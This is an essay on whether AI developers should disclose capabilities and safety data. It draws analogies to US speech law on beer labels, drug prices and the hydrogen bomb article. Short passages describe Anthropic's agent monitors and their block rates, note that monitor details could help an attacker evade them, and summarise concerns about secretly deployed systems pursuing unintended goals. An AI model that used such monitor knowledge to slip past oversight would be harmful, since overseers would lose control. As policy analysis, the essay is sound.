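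Readers can also overreact to a number if they don't know what it means. Anthropic appeared to claim that its Mythos model had made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for not making clear what it meant or how much it believed the claim, and for publishing almost nothing about the survey behind it. If the claim were literally true, the post's author would have expected powerful AI much sooner. A rival reading the claim might speed up for no good reason. For anyone worried about a race, publishing a dramatic figure without explaining it may therefore be worse than explaining it fully or publishing nothing.

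Fuller data can also make progress look slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares popular forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. The comparison isn't conclusive, because staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would make progress look slower than it is. But nobody outside these companies could have attempted it without their data. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had not released anything as detailed.

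### A public estimate more confident than the private one

Anthropic said in its public report of August 2026 that its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2, but it was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The distinction matters because Anthropic had made commitments that depended on it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had set a threshold: AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic planned to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its AI development. Readers who didn't know that the company might have crossed the threshold had no reason to ask whether it had finished those steps.

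The public went without that information for about twelve weeks. On 14 August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated Anthropic's public estimate, and METR published its correction on 5 November. Between those dates, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down, so people debated his proposal using a more reassuring figure than the one in Anthropic's private analysis. After the correction, Cotra, who worked at METR by then, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

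The missing caveat would probably not have helped a rival, because it contained no method and competitors were unlikely to change their plans on learning that an estimate was less certain than it had looked. In this case, Anthropic could have given the public much more useful information at little or no risk of speeding up the race.

### Safety methods that stay inside one company

When a company keeps a safety method secret, other companies can't copy it. In 2017 Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Other developers adopted the idea, and it became a standard way of making language models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The same training also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and the success of ChatGPT attracted a great deal of money to the field. Publishing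 the method spread a safety technique but probably also helped speed up the race, and nobody has convincingly measured which effect was larger.

Monitoring is a more recent example with less obvious commercial value. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One monitoring system checks each action before an agent carries it out, and another reviews the agents' activity afterwards. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents that month, and the first system blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Anthropic sent about 50 high-priority cases a week from the second system to human reviewers.

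These figures give another developer something to compare itself with. If it runs thousands of agents and its monitor never blocks anything, that may mean the agents are unusually well behaved or that the monitor is not working. To build a better monitor, it would also need to know what Anthropic's looks for, how many harmful actions it misses and how often it stops harmless ones. An attacker might use some of those details to evade the monitor, which is a reason to share them only with other developers. But adopting the monitor would hardly help a rival build more powerful AI sooner, except perhaps by letting it trust its agents with more work.

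Less is lost when the method is easy to reinvent. Any company that runs AI agents can think of checking their actions, so keeping the general idea secret would do little harm. Withholding the results of a long series of trials would do more harm, because every other developer would have to repeat the same failures, possibly with systems that had become more dangerous by then.

### What governments can see

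Governments often learn about AI progress from products, which can mislead them. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, was exactly on trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, but many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* blamed faults in the launch and a name that had led people to expect a much bigger model. Soon after the launch, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the world might be in the "best case scenario for AI" and called predictions of catastrophic job losses overhyped.

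Secrecy was only a small part of that problem. METR's measurements were public, and OpenAI had said that more capable models were coming. An official who wanted to know how fast AI was improving could have found out. The episode suggests that publishing good information doesn't ensure that the right people use it.

By late 2026, officials who relied on public information faced a more serious problem, because released models did not clearly show that AI progress was accelerating. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at those models could still argue that AI had made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made that hard to believe. Rodriguez writes that METR saw results for three internal models that were better than anything available to the public. A government that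 waited for those models to be released would have recognised the acceleration months later than Anthropic did.

Even without secrecy, official advice has trouble keeping up with AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio and backed by thirty countries, first appeared in January 2025. By October, Bengio and colleagues had decided that one report a year was too slow and published an update. In those nine months or so, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. If developers keep their best results private for another six months, advisers will be describing systems that the companies have already replaced.

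A government can get this information without publication. Zvi supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks legislators should see METR's full report. If Congress could keep the information confidential, this would deal with much of the delay without informing competitors. But voters, journalists and other governments would not know what the companies had told Congress, so they would have little basis for judging whether Congress had responded sensibly.

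### Developing advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, argued in 2025 that it would be both unsafe and unethical for a company to secretly develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He was mainly worried that a company would automate its own research and keep the resulting systems internal for months.

One of his reasons was technical. Very few people would know what such a company had built, and only some of them would be experts in controlling AI. They would work under great time pressure, and many would have a stake in the project's success. If the system was pursuing goals its makers had not intended, the researchers most likely to notice might well be outside the company. His other reason was political. Whoever controlled such a system might gain enormous power before legislators, courts or the public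 knew the system existed.

Although they disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to be, Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball jointly proposed in 2024 that developers disclose the capabilities of systems still in development, the goals and principles they train models to follow, and their reasons for thinking the systems safe. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers. Kokotajlo was not asking companies to publish instructions for building their systems.

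The usual argument for withholding this information is that disclosing it could set off a race. If a company announced that AI now did most of its research, its competitors might move staff and computing power to automating their own, and a foreign government might start a crash programme or try to steal the system. GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind gives this argument some support.

Both sides can accept that outside experts would find some problems and that rivals would gain some time. They disagree about the size of each effect. Suppose, for illustration, that outside scrutiny would lower the chance of a disaster by 3 percentage points, and each month of lead lost to rivals would raise it by 1 point. Openness would then reduce the risk only if it saved rivals less than three months.

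| Invented example: months saved for rivals | Effect of outside scrutiny | Effect of the smaller lead | Change in the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 points | +1 point | −2 points |
| 3 | −3 points | +3 points | none |
| 5 | −3 points | +5 points | +2 points |

How much a lost month matters would depend on the size of the lead. The benefit of scrutiny would depend on when the company discloses the system, because experts need time to examine it. Disclosure a week before the company starts using the system may be too late.

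For the kind of disclosure Kokotajlo wants, the number of months is probably small, because the leading developers already know that automating AI research is valuable and that Anthropic is speeding up. A foreign government that had not been paying attention might react much more strongly, but nobody has a good estimate of that effect. Publishing the methods behind the acceleration would be riskier, but Kokotajlo's case depends very little on doing so, because outsiders can judge most of a safety argument without knowing how to train the model.

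### When cigarette makers stopped advertising tar

Competition can also push companies to make their products safer, and withholding information may then stop a beneficial race. The economist John Calfee, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thought this had happened with cigarettes. In the late 1950s, as evidence grew that smoking caused cancer, American manufacturers competed to advertise the lowest tar and nicotine in what people called the "tar derby". According to Calfee, the average tar and nicotine in the cigarettes people smoked fell by more than a third in a few years.

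The FTC objected to the advertisements because companies measured tar in different ways, so their figures often conflicted, and because the figures implied an unproven health benefit. In early 1960 it persuaded manufacturers to stop making tar and nicotine claims in their advertising. Calfee argued that this removed much of their reason to keep lowering tar, since a company that made a milder cigarette could no longer tell smokers how it compared with other brands. Manufacturers went back to advertising flavour and pleasure. In 1966 the FTC allowed the figures again, provided that companies used a standard test.

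Later research cast doubt on whether the race had been worthwhile. The standard test used a machine that smoked every cigarette the same way. Smokers who switched to low-tar brands often took more or deeper puffs, or covered the tiny ventilation holes that diluted the smoke, and so took in much more tar than the machine had measured. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that changes in cigarette design over the previous fifty years had not meaningfully benefited public health. Some smokers may even have switched to a low-tar brand instead of quitting. The FTC withdrew its support for the test in 2008, and Congress restricted words such as "light" and "low" on cigarettes the following year.

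Calfee may still have been right that the 1960 agreement stopped companies from competing to lower tar, but later evidence shows that tar was the wrong measure to compete on. In the 1950s, the makers of Kent cigarettes had promoted a new filter as protection for smokers' health, and for several years that filter contained asbestos.

AI developers could make the same mistake. Anthropic wants other companies to publish data comparable with its own on the pace of AI development, and Business Today reports that it also disclosed how much computing power it uses for safety. In one week of July 2026, this was about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development. If every developer published this share, customers and employees might put pressure on the companies with the lowest shares, and some might do more safety work as a result. But a company could also raise its share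 by reclassifying ordinary product testing as safety research. Anthropic notes that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on people than on computers. An outside evaluator would need to check what each company had counted before anyone could tell which companies were becoming more careful.

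## How US courts have judged speech bans meant to prevent a competitive race

American governments have banned truthful statements about beer, prescription drugs and houses because they feared the statements would make people compete harder or panic. These bans are a close legal parallel to withholding AI results to avoid a race, and courts demanded reasons and evidence for them. Judges mostly agreed that the governments' concerns were legitimate, but they struck the bans down, usually because nobody had shown that the statement would cause the harm or that banning it would prevent the harm.

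### The Central Hudson test

Most of these cases concern commercial speech, such as advertising and labels, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than political argument or research. The Supreme Court set out its usual test for restrictions on commercial speech in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York had told electricity companies to stop advertising that encouraged people to use more power, and it kept the ban after the shortage ended. The Court went through four steps:

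1. The speech must concern something lawful and must not mislead. A government can ban speech that fails this step.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting the speech.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must be no more extensive than necessary.

New York's ban passed the third step because the justices thought it obvious that advertising increases demand for electricity. It failed the fourth because it also stopped companies from promoting energy-saving equipment, such as heat pumps.

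In 1989 the Court relaxed the fourth step, explaining that it requires a reasonable fit between the aim and the restriction, not the mildest restriction that would work. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) it tightened the third step, holding that a government cannot rely on speculation and must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it "to a material degree". The third step is the hardest for anything like the race argument to satisfy, because a race may happen whether or not a particular fact becomes public.

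### Why brewers wanted the ban

The closest case to the race argument began in 1933, when Prohibition was ending and brewing beer became legal again in much of the United States. In November 1934 a federal agency held a hearing on beer labels. Its draft rules banned boasts such as "extra strength" but allowed brewers to state the alcohol percentage. *Brief for the Petitioner* (Days, Hunger and colleagues, 1994), the government's written argument to the Supreme Court, quotes witnesses who unanimously wanted the percentage banned too.

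Some witnesses described a race. One said that a local brewer had tried to sell beer with limited alcohol but had to make it stronger to meet the competition. Others predicted that beer would become weaker again if labels did not mention its strength. In 1935 Congress banned statements of alcohol content on beer labels unless state law required them.

This is real evidence of what people called a strength war, but it came from companies that expected to gain from ending it. A witness pointed out that stronger beer cost more to make, and others hoped that weaker beer would placate people who still opposed drinking. Martin, Oade and Nirenberg (1992), in *Alcohol Content Labeling and Advertising*, describe the law as partly an attempt to prevent rising costs and competition among hundreds of new breweries. Oade was the lawyer for Coors, the brewer that challenged the ban, so he had reason to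 stress this motive, but the brewers' own testimony supports him. The brewers had both commercial and public-spirited reasons to want information withheld, as AI developers often do.

The testimony also mixed up competition over strength with false claims about it. A lawyer for the industry complained that some brewers "went haywire" and printed numbers suggesting far more alcohol than the beer contained. Brewers at the time could not reliably measure strength to within about half a percentage point. Accurate labels might have calmed the war of 1934, since it was partly fought with false claims. By the 1980s brewers could measure alcohol precisely, so evidence from 1934 was a poor guide to what a truthful label would do.

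### What the government could prove about beer labels

In April 1987 Coors asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms for permission to print the alcohol content of its beer, because it believed drinkers wrongly thought its beer was weaker than other brands. The Bureau refused, and Coors sued.

The government did not at first defend the ban. The Department of Justice argued in a 1987 letter that it would fail the courts' test and that checking labels for accuracy would be less restrictive. The House of Representatives defended the ban instead, and the trial judge, Zita Weinshienk, ruled for Coors in 1989. The administration then changed its position and joined the appeal.

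In 1991 the federal appeals court in Denver sent the case back for a trial. It accepted that preventing strength wars was a substantial interest, even though the beer market had changed greatly since 1935. But it thought the connection between advertising and strength wars was "not self-evident", so the government would have to prove it.

At the trial, the government relied mostly on evidence about malt liquor, the strongest kind of beer, which made up about 3 percent of the market. Its drinkers chose it largely for its strength, and its makers broke the rules by promoting it with words such as "power" and "dynamite". The chairman of the Pabst brewery testified that he would "play follow the leader" on alcohol content. The government also had evidence that Coors had handed out wallet cards comparing the strength of its beers with its competitors'.

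Evidence from Britain and Canada was more directly relevant because labels there showed alcohol content. Days and colleagues noted that people in Britain had moved towards stronger drinks since this labelling began, and that Coors's own beer was stronger in Canada than in the United States. Weinshienk was not persuaded. She said that the difference between Canadian and American beer was very small, that many other things could explain it, and that nobody had shown that Canada had a strength war. A survey suggested that drinkers in both countries wanted to know the alcohol content, often so that they could drink less.

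In October 1992 she upheld the ban on stating alcohol content in advertisements, because a brewer could use the figure to sell its beer as the strongest. She struck down the same ban for labels, because she found no credible evidence that merely printing the figure on a can would promote the beer that way.

The government appealed, and in 1993 the appeals court agreed with the trial judge. Coors did not dispute that strength wars were a threat. The critical question was whether a factual percentage on a label made one more likely. The judges found that the evidence about malt liquor did not settle this, because its makers had mostly promoted it with suggestive words rather than percentages. They also saw no evidence of strength wars in states or countries that already required the figure on labels. Uncontested evidence showed that most American drinkers cared more about taste and calories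 than strength, and extra alcohol worsens the taste and adds calories.

The government had argued that Coors would use the label to shed its reputation for weak beer, and that Congress wanted to prevent this kind of competition. The court thought it more plausible that the label would reduce competition over strength, because Coors would have no reason to brew a stronger beer if it could correct the mistake by printing the alcohol content. Similarly, an AI developer whose investors wrongly believe that it has fallen behind may feel less pressure to launch something early if it can show them an accurate score.

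The appeals court never properly answered the government's question of why the same evidence was good enough to ban the figure in advertisements but not on labels, since a label is a kind of advertisement. Weinshienk's distinction is sensible, though it depends on how a seller uses a fact, which can be hard to police. It has a counterpart in AI, where a score in a technical appendix may provoke rivals much less than the same score at the centre of a launch campaign.

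### Why the Supreme Court rejected the ban

In April 1995 all nine justices ruled for Coors. The main opinion, *Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co* (Thomas, 1995), accepted that the government had a substantial interest in preventing strength wars. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co* quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's reason, which was that promoting strong beer "could lead to greater alcoholism and its attendant social costs". But he concluded that the ban could not achieve this aim, because other federal rules allowed or even required brewers and distillers to give drinkers the same kind of information:

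| Where the information appeared | Federal rule |
|---|---|
| Beer labels | Alcohol content banned unless state law required it |
| Beer advertisements | Alcohol content banned only in states that also banned it, at most 18 |
| Wine labels | Alcohol content required above 14 percent |
| Spirits labels | Alcohol content permitted |
| The words "malt liquor" on strong beer | Permitted |

Thomas wrote that advertisements would probably be more effective than labels in a strength war, so it made no sense to let advertisements state a beer's strength in most of the country while banning that information from labels. He also found it odd to hide the strength of beer while showing the strength of whisky. And a drinker who wanted strong beer did not need a percentage, because the words "malt liquor" were enough to identify it.

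The government argued from common sense that fewer people will choose a beer for its strength if they cannot see how strong it is. Thomas agreed, but this did not show that the ban had any noticeable effect once people could get the same information elsewhere. The government also argued that the ban had prevented strength wars since 1935. Thomas replied that their absence might be due to "any number of factors". If an AI developer stays silent and no race follows, it faces the same difficulty in showing that its silence was the reason.

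The appeals court accepted that the 1934 testimony described a strength war, but the government failed to show that labels would start another or that the ban had been preventing one. First Amendment Encyclopedia therefore overstates the failure when it claims that the government could not produce any evidence that a strength war had ever happened.

The ban also failed the fourth step. Coors had suggested that the government could limit the alcohol in beer, forbid marketing that emphasised strength, or ban alcohol figures only on malt liquor labels. Thomas agreed that each option could help prevent strength wars while interfering less with speech.

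The government had already given reasons for rejecting some of these options. A federal limit on alcohol content would have overridden the limits that states set. Days and colleagues also argued that a ban covering only strong beer would reveal what it was meant to hide. If brewers had to print the strength of weaker beers but could not print it for beers above 5 percent, drinkers would soon realise that a missing figure meant strong beer. Thomas did not discuss this argument, but it is a good one, because partial secrecy works badly when people know the rule for what is secret. Flerov reasoned similarly when he noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

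Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but would not have used the four-step test. The label on a Coors bottle would have said the beer was 4.73 percent alcohol. If a consumer group had printed the same words on a magazine cover, he noted, nobody would have called them commercial speech. He thought Congress could require brewers to explain the dangers of drinking, or limit the alcohol in beer, but could not "blindfold the public".

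The government lost largely because its rules contradicted one another. The Court did not find that publishing alcohol content never causes strength wars, so a more consistent ban supported by better evidence might have passed the third step. Congress never removed the ban from the statute, and Libation Law Blog's *Why the Government Tried to Keep ABV Off Beer Labels* (2018) tells readers who look it up that they don't have to follow it.

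### Beer after 1993

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms suspended the label ban in 1993, after the trial ruling, so brewers have had more than thirty years to start a strength war.

Alcohol researchers estimate that American beer averaged between roughly 4.5 and 5 percent alcohol in both the early 1990s and the 2010s. At first, though, the popularity of "ice" beers, which typically had about 5.5 percent, seemed to support the government. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that supported the ban, told the Supreme Court that these beers had become popular because their labels showed that they contained more alcohol. But brewers had also just introduced them from Canada with heavy advertising about a new freezing process, and the fashion did not last. In 2001 Bud Light, at 4.2 percent, became the best-selling beer in the country.

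This is weak evidence that labels do not cause strength wars. Federal law allowed brewers to print the figure but did not require it, and many left it off. Tastes and state laws also changed over the same period. Any of these factors could have hidden a modest effect.

An average can also hide a race among a few producers. In 2009 and 2010 the Scottish brewery BrewDog and the German brewery Schorschbräu publicly competed to make the strongest beer, and the record rose from about 32 to 55 percent alcohol in less than a year. They sold so few bottles that the contest hardly mattered to public health. But in AI, the most capable systems are the ones that people fear most, so a race between two leading developers could be dangerous even if a disclosure had no effect on the rest of the industry.

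### Price wars and careful pharmacists

The beer case, *Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co.* (1995), was about whether information pushes competitors in a harmful direction. *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976) was also about whether competition makes pharmacists less careful.

Virginia treated advertising prescription drug prices as professional misconduct for pharmacists. Customers had no easy way to compare prices, which may be why prices varied widely. In Richmond, 40 tablets of one antibiotic cost from $2.59 to $6.00. The state argued that a conscientious pharmacist spends time checking prescriptions and advising customers, and has to charge for it. It said that if a careless competitor could advertise lower prices, the conscientious pharmacist would have to become careless too or go out of business.

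This is almost exactly how Wasil and colleagues expect cautious AI developers to behave when others overtake them. The Court took the worry seriously but struck down the ban by seven votes to one, four years before it devised the Central Hudson test. Virginia already licensed pharmacists and could punish those who fell below its standards, so it could protect customers without keeping them ignorant. The Court also pointed out that the ban did not stop a pharmacist from cutting corners and, by protecting him from competition, let him charge a high price for poor service.

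Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, called the state's approach "highly paternalistic". He said the alternative was to assume that people would make sensible choices if they had enough information. But that assumption is about customers, and the state's argument depended on how pharmacists would behave. Well-informed customers can choose a careful pharmacist only if they can recognise one, and they can compare prices much more easily than they can compare how careful pharmacists are.

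The Court did not have data on whether price advertising made pharmacists less careful, but some evidence later came from a similar profession, optometry. Around 1980, economists at the Federal Trade Commission sent trained people posing as patients to optometrists in several cities, only some of which restricted advertising. Eye examinations and glasses cost less where optometrists could advertise, and the quality of care was on average no worse. Optometrists who advertised tended to give less thorough examinations than those who did not, but less thorough examinations were about as common in cities that restricted advertising as in cities that allowed it. This fits the Court's remark that people inclined to cut corners will do so anyway.

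The Court's answer is much less reassuring for AI because it depended on Virginia's power to regulate pharmacists directly, and US companies do not need a licence to train an AI model. A regulator that can inspect what developers do has little reason to control what they publish. Where no regulator can inspect them, someone might defend withholding information as the only protection available, but that defence would not show that withholding works.

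### "For Sale" signs and panic selling

*Linmark Associates v. Township of Willingboro* (1977) was about signs that told people what others were doing, as an announcement that a competitor has pulled ahead would. Willingboro, in New Jersey, was losing white residents while its non-white population grew quickly. The town council feared that white homeowners who saw many "For Sale" signs would conclude that their neighbours were leaving and rush to sell before prices fell, putting up more signs. In 1974 the council banned the signs to keep the town racially integrated.

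The Supreme Court agreed that integration was an important goal but unanimously struck down the ban. The evidence did not show that many white residents were selling in a panic, and signs stood in front of only about 2 percent of homes, so they were unlikely to be a major cause of any panic. The town also had not shown that removing the signs would make people less aware of sales, since residents could still learn from an estate agent or a newspaper that a house was on the market.

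The Court's more basic objection, which better evidence would not have removed, was that the town was hiding accurate information from people who needed it to decide where to live and raise their families. If a town could do that because residents might respond badly, it could hide almost any unwelcome fact about itself. The Court said Willingboro was free to tell people how many white residents were staying, and it suggested "Not for Sale" signs.

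An AI developer could similarly respond to the risk of panic by publishing more. A competitor that hears only that a rival has made a breakthrough may assume the worst, and a fuller account of the rival's progress might calm it. But this works only if the full facts are reassuring, as they were in Willingboro, where the township could truthfully say that most residents were staying. The facts would not reassure competitors if the developer were about to overtake them.

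### Evidence that failed and evidence that succeeded

The Supreme Court explained what it means by speculation most clearly in *Edenfield v. Fane*. Scott Fane, an accountant, had built a practice in New Jersey by telephoning businesses and offering them lower fees. He then moved to Florida, where the state's Board of Accountancy prohibited such calls. The board argued that an accountant who needed business enough to ask for it might "bend the rules" for a client, and that competition for clients would therefore damage the independence that audits require.

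The board's main evidence was a statement by one of its former chairmen. It had no studies showing that accountants who approached businesses were less honest or less independent, and it could not describe a single incident. The lack of examples was particularly damaging because 21 states had no specific restrictions on such approaches, so if the board's theory was right, there should have been plenty of incidents. A report by the accountants' national institute also tended to contradict the board. The Court ruled for Fane by eight votes to one.

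Two years later, and two months after the Coors decision, Florida won a case by presenting evidence. *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995) was about a rule that prohibited lawyers from writing to offer their services to accident victims or their families for 30 days after the accident. The Florida Bar, which regulates lawyers in the state, had studied lawyers' advertising for two years and gave the courts a 106-page summary. Lawyers in Florida were sending about 700,000 letters a year offering their services, about 40 percent of them to accident victims or survivors. In one survey, 54 percent of Florida adults said that contacting people about an accident violated their privacy. Among people who had received lawyers' letters, 27 percent thought less of the legal profession and the courts as a result. The summary also included newspaper criticism and complaints from recipients.

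The justices found this sufficient by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Court did not require empirical data to come with extensive background information, and that governments could also rely on history, common sense and studies from other places. She also stressed that the rule lasted only 30 days and left lawyers many other ways to reach the public.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had written the *Edenfield* opinion, thought the evidence was far from sufficient. The summary did not include the surveys themselves, gave little information about how many people had taken part or how the Bar had chosen them, and did not explain the methods. At most about a third of its pages concerned letters from lawyers, and only two of those pages summarised a study of what Floridians thought about such letters. Some of the lawyers' comments were favourable. Kennedy also objected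 that the rule let insurers and lawyers for the other side contact a victim immediately while making lawyers who might have helped the victim wait.

Kennedy's criticism of the methods is convincing, and it is hard to see why the Court should require so much more evidence in *Edenfield* than in *Went For It*. But Florida did have the advantage in *Went For It* that a survey could measure the harm fairly directly, by asking people whether they felt intruded upon and had lost respect for lawyers. It would be far harder to show by survey that publishing a result makes AI developers careless, because an executive may not know how the company would respond to a rival's announcement and has an obvious reason not to admit that it would cut corners.

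The length of the restriction probably mattered too. A 30-day wait is easier to justify than a permanent ban because it burdens speakers less and may cover most of the period in which the speech does harm. Delaying the publication of AI results would also require evidence, such as an estimate of the months gained, but a modest benefit could be enough to justify it.

A government can lose in court even if it was right about the facts. The Central Hudson test puts the burden of proof on the government, so a ban fails when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the First Amendment, some harmful speech goes unrestricted so that governments can't suppress speech on a hunch. Someone who cares only about reducing the risk from AI might want to assign the burden of proof differently.

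### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Coors case is most comparable to withholding facts about a developer's position in the AI race. Readers can use Microsoft's log-perplexity score, like the alcohol percentage on a beer label, to compare a product with others but not to make it. Both sides in the case accepted that brewers might compete on strength, but the government still lost because it could not connect that danger to the percentage on the label.

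US law usually protects AI research papers more than beer labels. If a US government banned a paper for its content, the courts would probably apply a much stricter test, under which the government must have a compelling interest and restrict as little speech as possible. Evidence too weak to justify keeping the alcohol percentage off a beer can would therefore be much too weak to justify suppressing a paper. An advertisement for an AI product is more like a label. Many documents fall in between, such as a table of test results that appears both in a paper and on a sales page. Stevens's example of the magazine cover shows how awkward it would be to protect the same table differently in each place.

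The comparison is less favourable to disclosure because AI could do much more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiding a fact has a 1 percent chance of preventing the harm from a race. Hiding it saves ten lives on average if the harm is a thousand deaths from extra drinking, and 10,000 if the harm is a disaster that kills a million people. It would be reasonable to act on weaker evidence in the second case. US courts sometimes accept weaker evidence when the stakes are high. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to foreign terrorist groups, and said that the government did not need hard proof that the training would lead to attacks.

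But larger stakes also increase the value of information that could prevent a disaster. If hiding a fact had a 1 percent chance of preventing the disaster, and publishing the same fact gave outside researchers a 2 percent chance, publishing would save twice as many lives on average, however many people were at risk. The size of the harm can justify acting under uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the developer should publish or stay silent.

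The beer label ban also differed in its audience, because it hid alcohol content from drinkers, while other brewers could still measure it. The 4.73 percent figure in Stevens's example came from an independent laboratory, and Coors's wallet cards listed the strength of its competitors' beers. Any race would have started with customers seeing the figures and buying stronger beer. Customers may also drive much of the competition over AI test scores, and rivals can usually run the tests themselves once a product is on sale.

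Withholding test results about an unreleased AI system is more likely to slow rivals than the beer-labeling ban was, because competitors could test any beer on sale but cannot test a model that another developer uses only internally. It also makes oversight harder, because it can keep the results from regulators, who could have tested the beer themselves.

The comparison with AI is weakest when the information withheld is a method. Publishing alcohol percentages could make brewers want to produce stronger beer, but they already knew how. A paper on training AI, such as the one on the Chinchilla scaling laws, can enable readers to do something they couldn't do before. The cases about labels, prices and signs therefore offer little guidance on withholding methods. Governments' attempts to keep technical papers from rival states are closer precedents.

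## How governments have restricted technical publications to slow rival states

US governments have repeatedly tried to keep technical knowledge from rival states by using court orders, research contracts and export licences to control what Americans publish. In the best-known case, the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but a newspaper printed much the same explanation within six months.

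### The test from the Pentagon Papers

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids publication in advance, such as an injunction against a newspaper or a rule that makes authors get a licence before they publish. US courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, partly because the public never sees the suppressed material and can't judge whether the order was justified.

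In June 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1971) ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. In a brief joint opinion, the Court said that the government carries a "heavy burden" when it asks for a prior restraint and had not met it, but did not explain what evidence would be enough. Later judges have looked for an answer in the justices' individual opinions.

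Justice William Brennan objected that the government had argued throughout that publication "could", "might" or "may" harm the country. He thought the First Amendment ruled out any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture" and required the government to prove that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause harm comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, believed that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that releasing them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The majority needed both votes, and lawyers often treat Stewart's phrase as the test.

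White also doubted that an injunction would do much good, since the newspapers had already begun publishing and many unauthorised people had copies. He left open whether he would have decided differently if Congress had authorised such injunctions. He also noted that the government might still prosecute the newspapers after publication.

An AI paper that helped a foreign competitor would rarely meet Stewart's test, because the harm, though possibly enormous, would be neither immediate nor certain. Before any disaster happened, the competitor would have to use the paper to make progress, and that progress would have to lead someone to act carelessly.

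### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents. He had pieced the design together from published sources, tours of weapons factories and conversations with people in the industry. He wanted citizens to know enough to form their own opinions about nuclear weapons, and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy did not work.

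In late February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy for fact-checking. Officials replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. *The H-Bomb Case* describes Knoll as "incredulous" that someone with Morland's background could so easily have uncovered what officials called perhaps the country's most important secret. The magazine turned down the offer, and the government sued on 8 March.

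This time the government could rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act restricts all data about the design of nuclear weapons that the government has not declassified, including a design that a private citizen works out alone. It forbids anyone from disclosing such data if they have reason to believe it will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren relied on sworn written statements. He had considered appointing a panel of experts but thought it would only add to the conflicting opinions. The Secretaries of State and Defense stated that publishing the article would help the hydrogen bomb spread to more countries. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs, stated that the article described the bomb's essential design, which he did not believe was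 in the public literature or known to scientists outside the weapons programme. On the other side, the physicist Theodore Postol drew partly on an article about the hydrogen bomb that Bethe had published. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information and that other countries already had it or could get it.

Warren believed Bethe. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the weapon also takes a large, sophisticated industry and many talented scientists. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country move faster, by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example was that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions, and nobody else noticed for about a year. He pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about twenty-six years after the first American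 test.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The French example shows that a missing idea can delay scientists, but it does not show that any country in 1979 was missing the ideas in Morland's article. Few countries had the bomb, but that may have been mainly because others lacked the industry, which Warren had just called indispensable, or because their governments did not want one. His opinion does not name a country that would benefit from the article or estimate how many months it would save.

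Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but someone could correct that later. Wrongly allowing publication might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which would be irreversible. He called this the "disparity of risk", and on 26 March he issued the injunction. He had first offered to appoint five mediators, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested, but the magazine wanted to fight the case.

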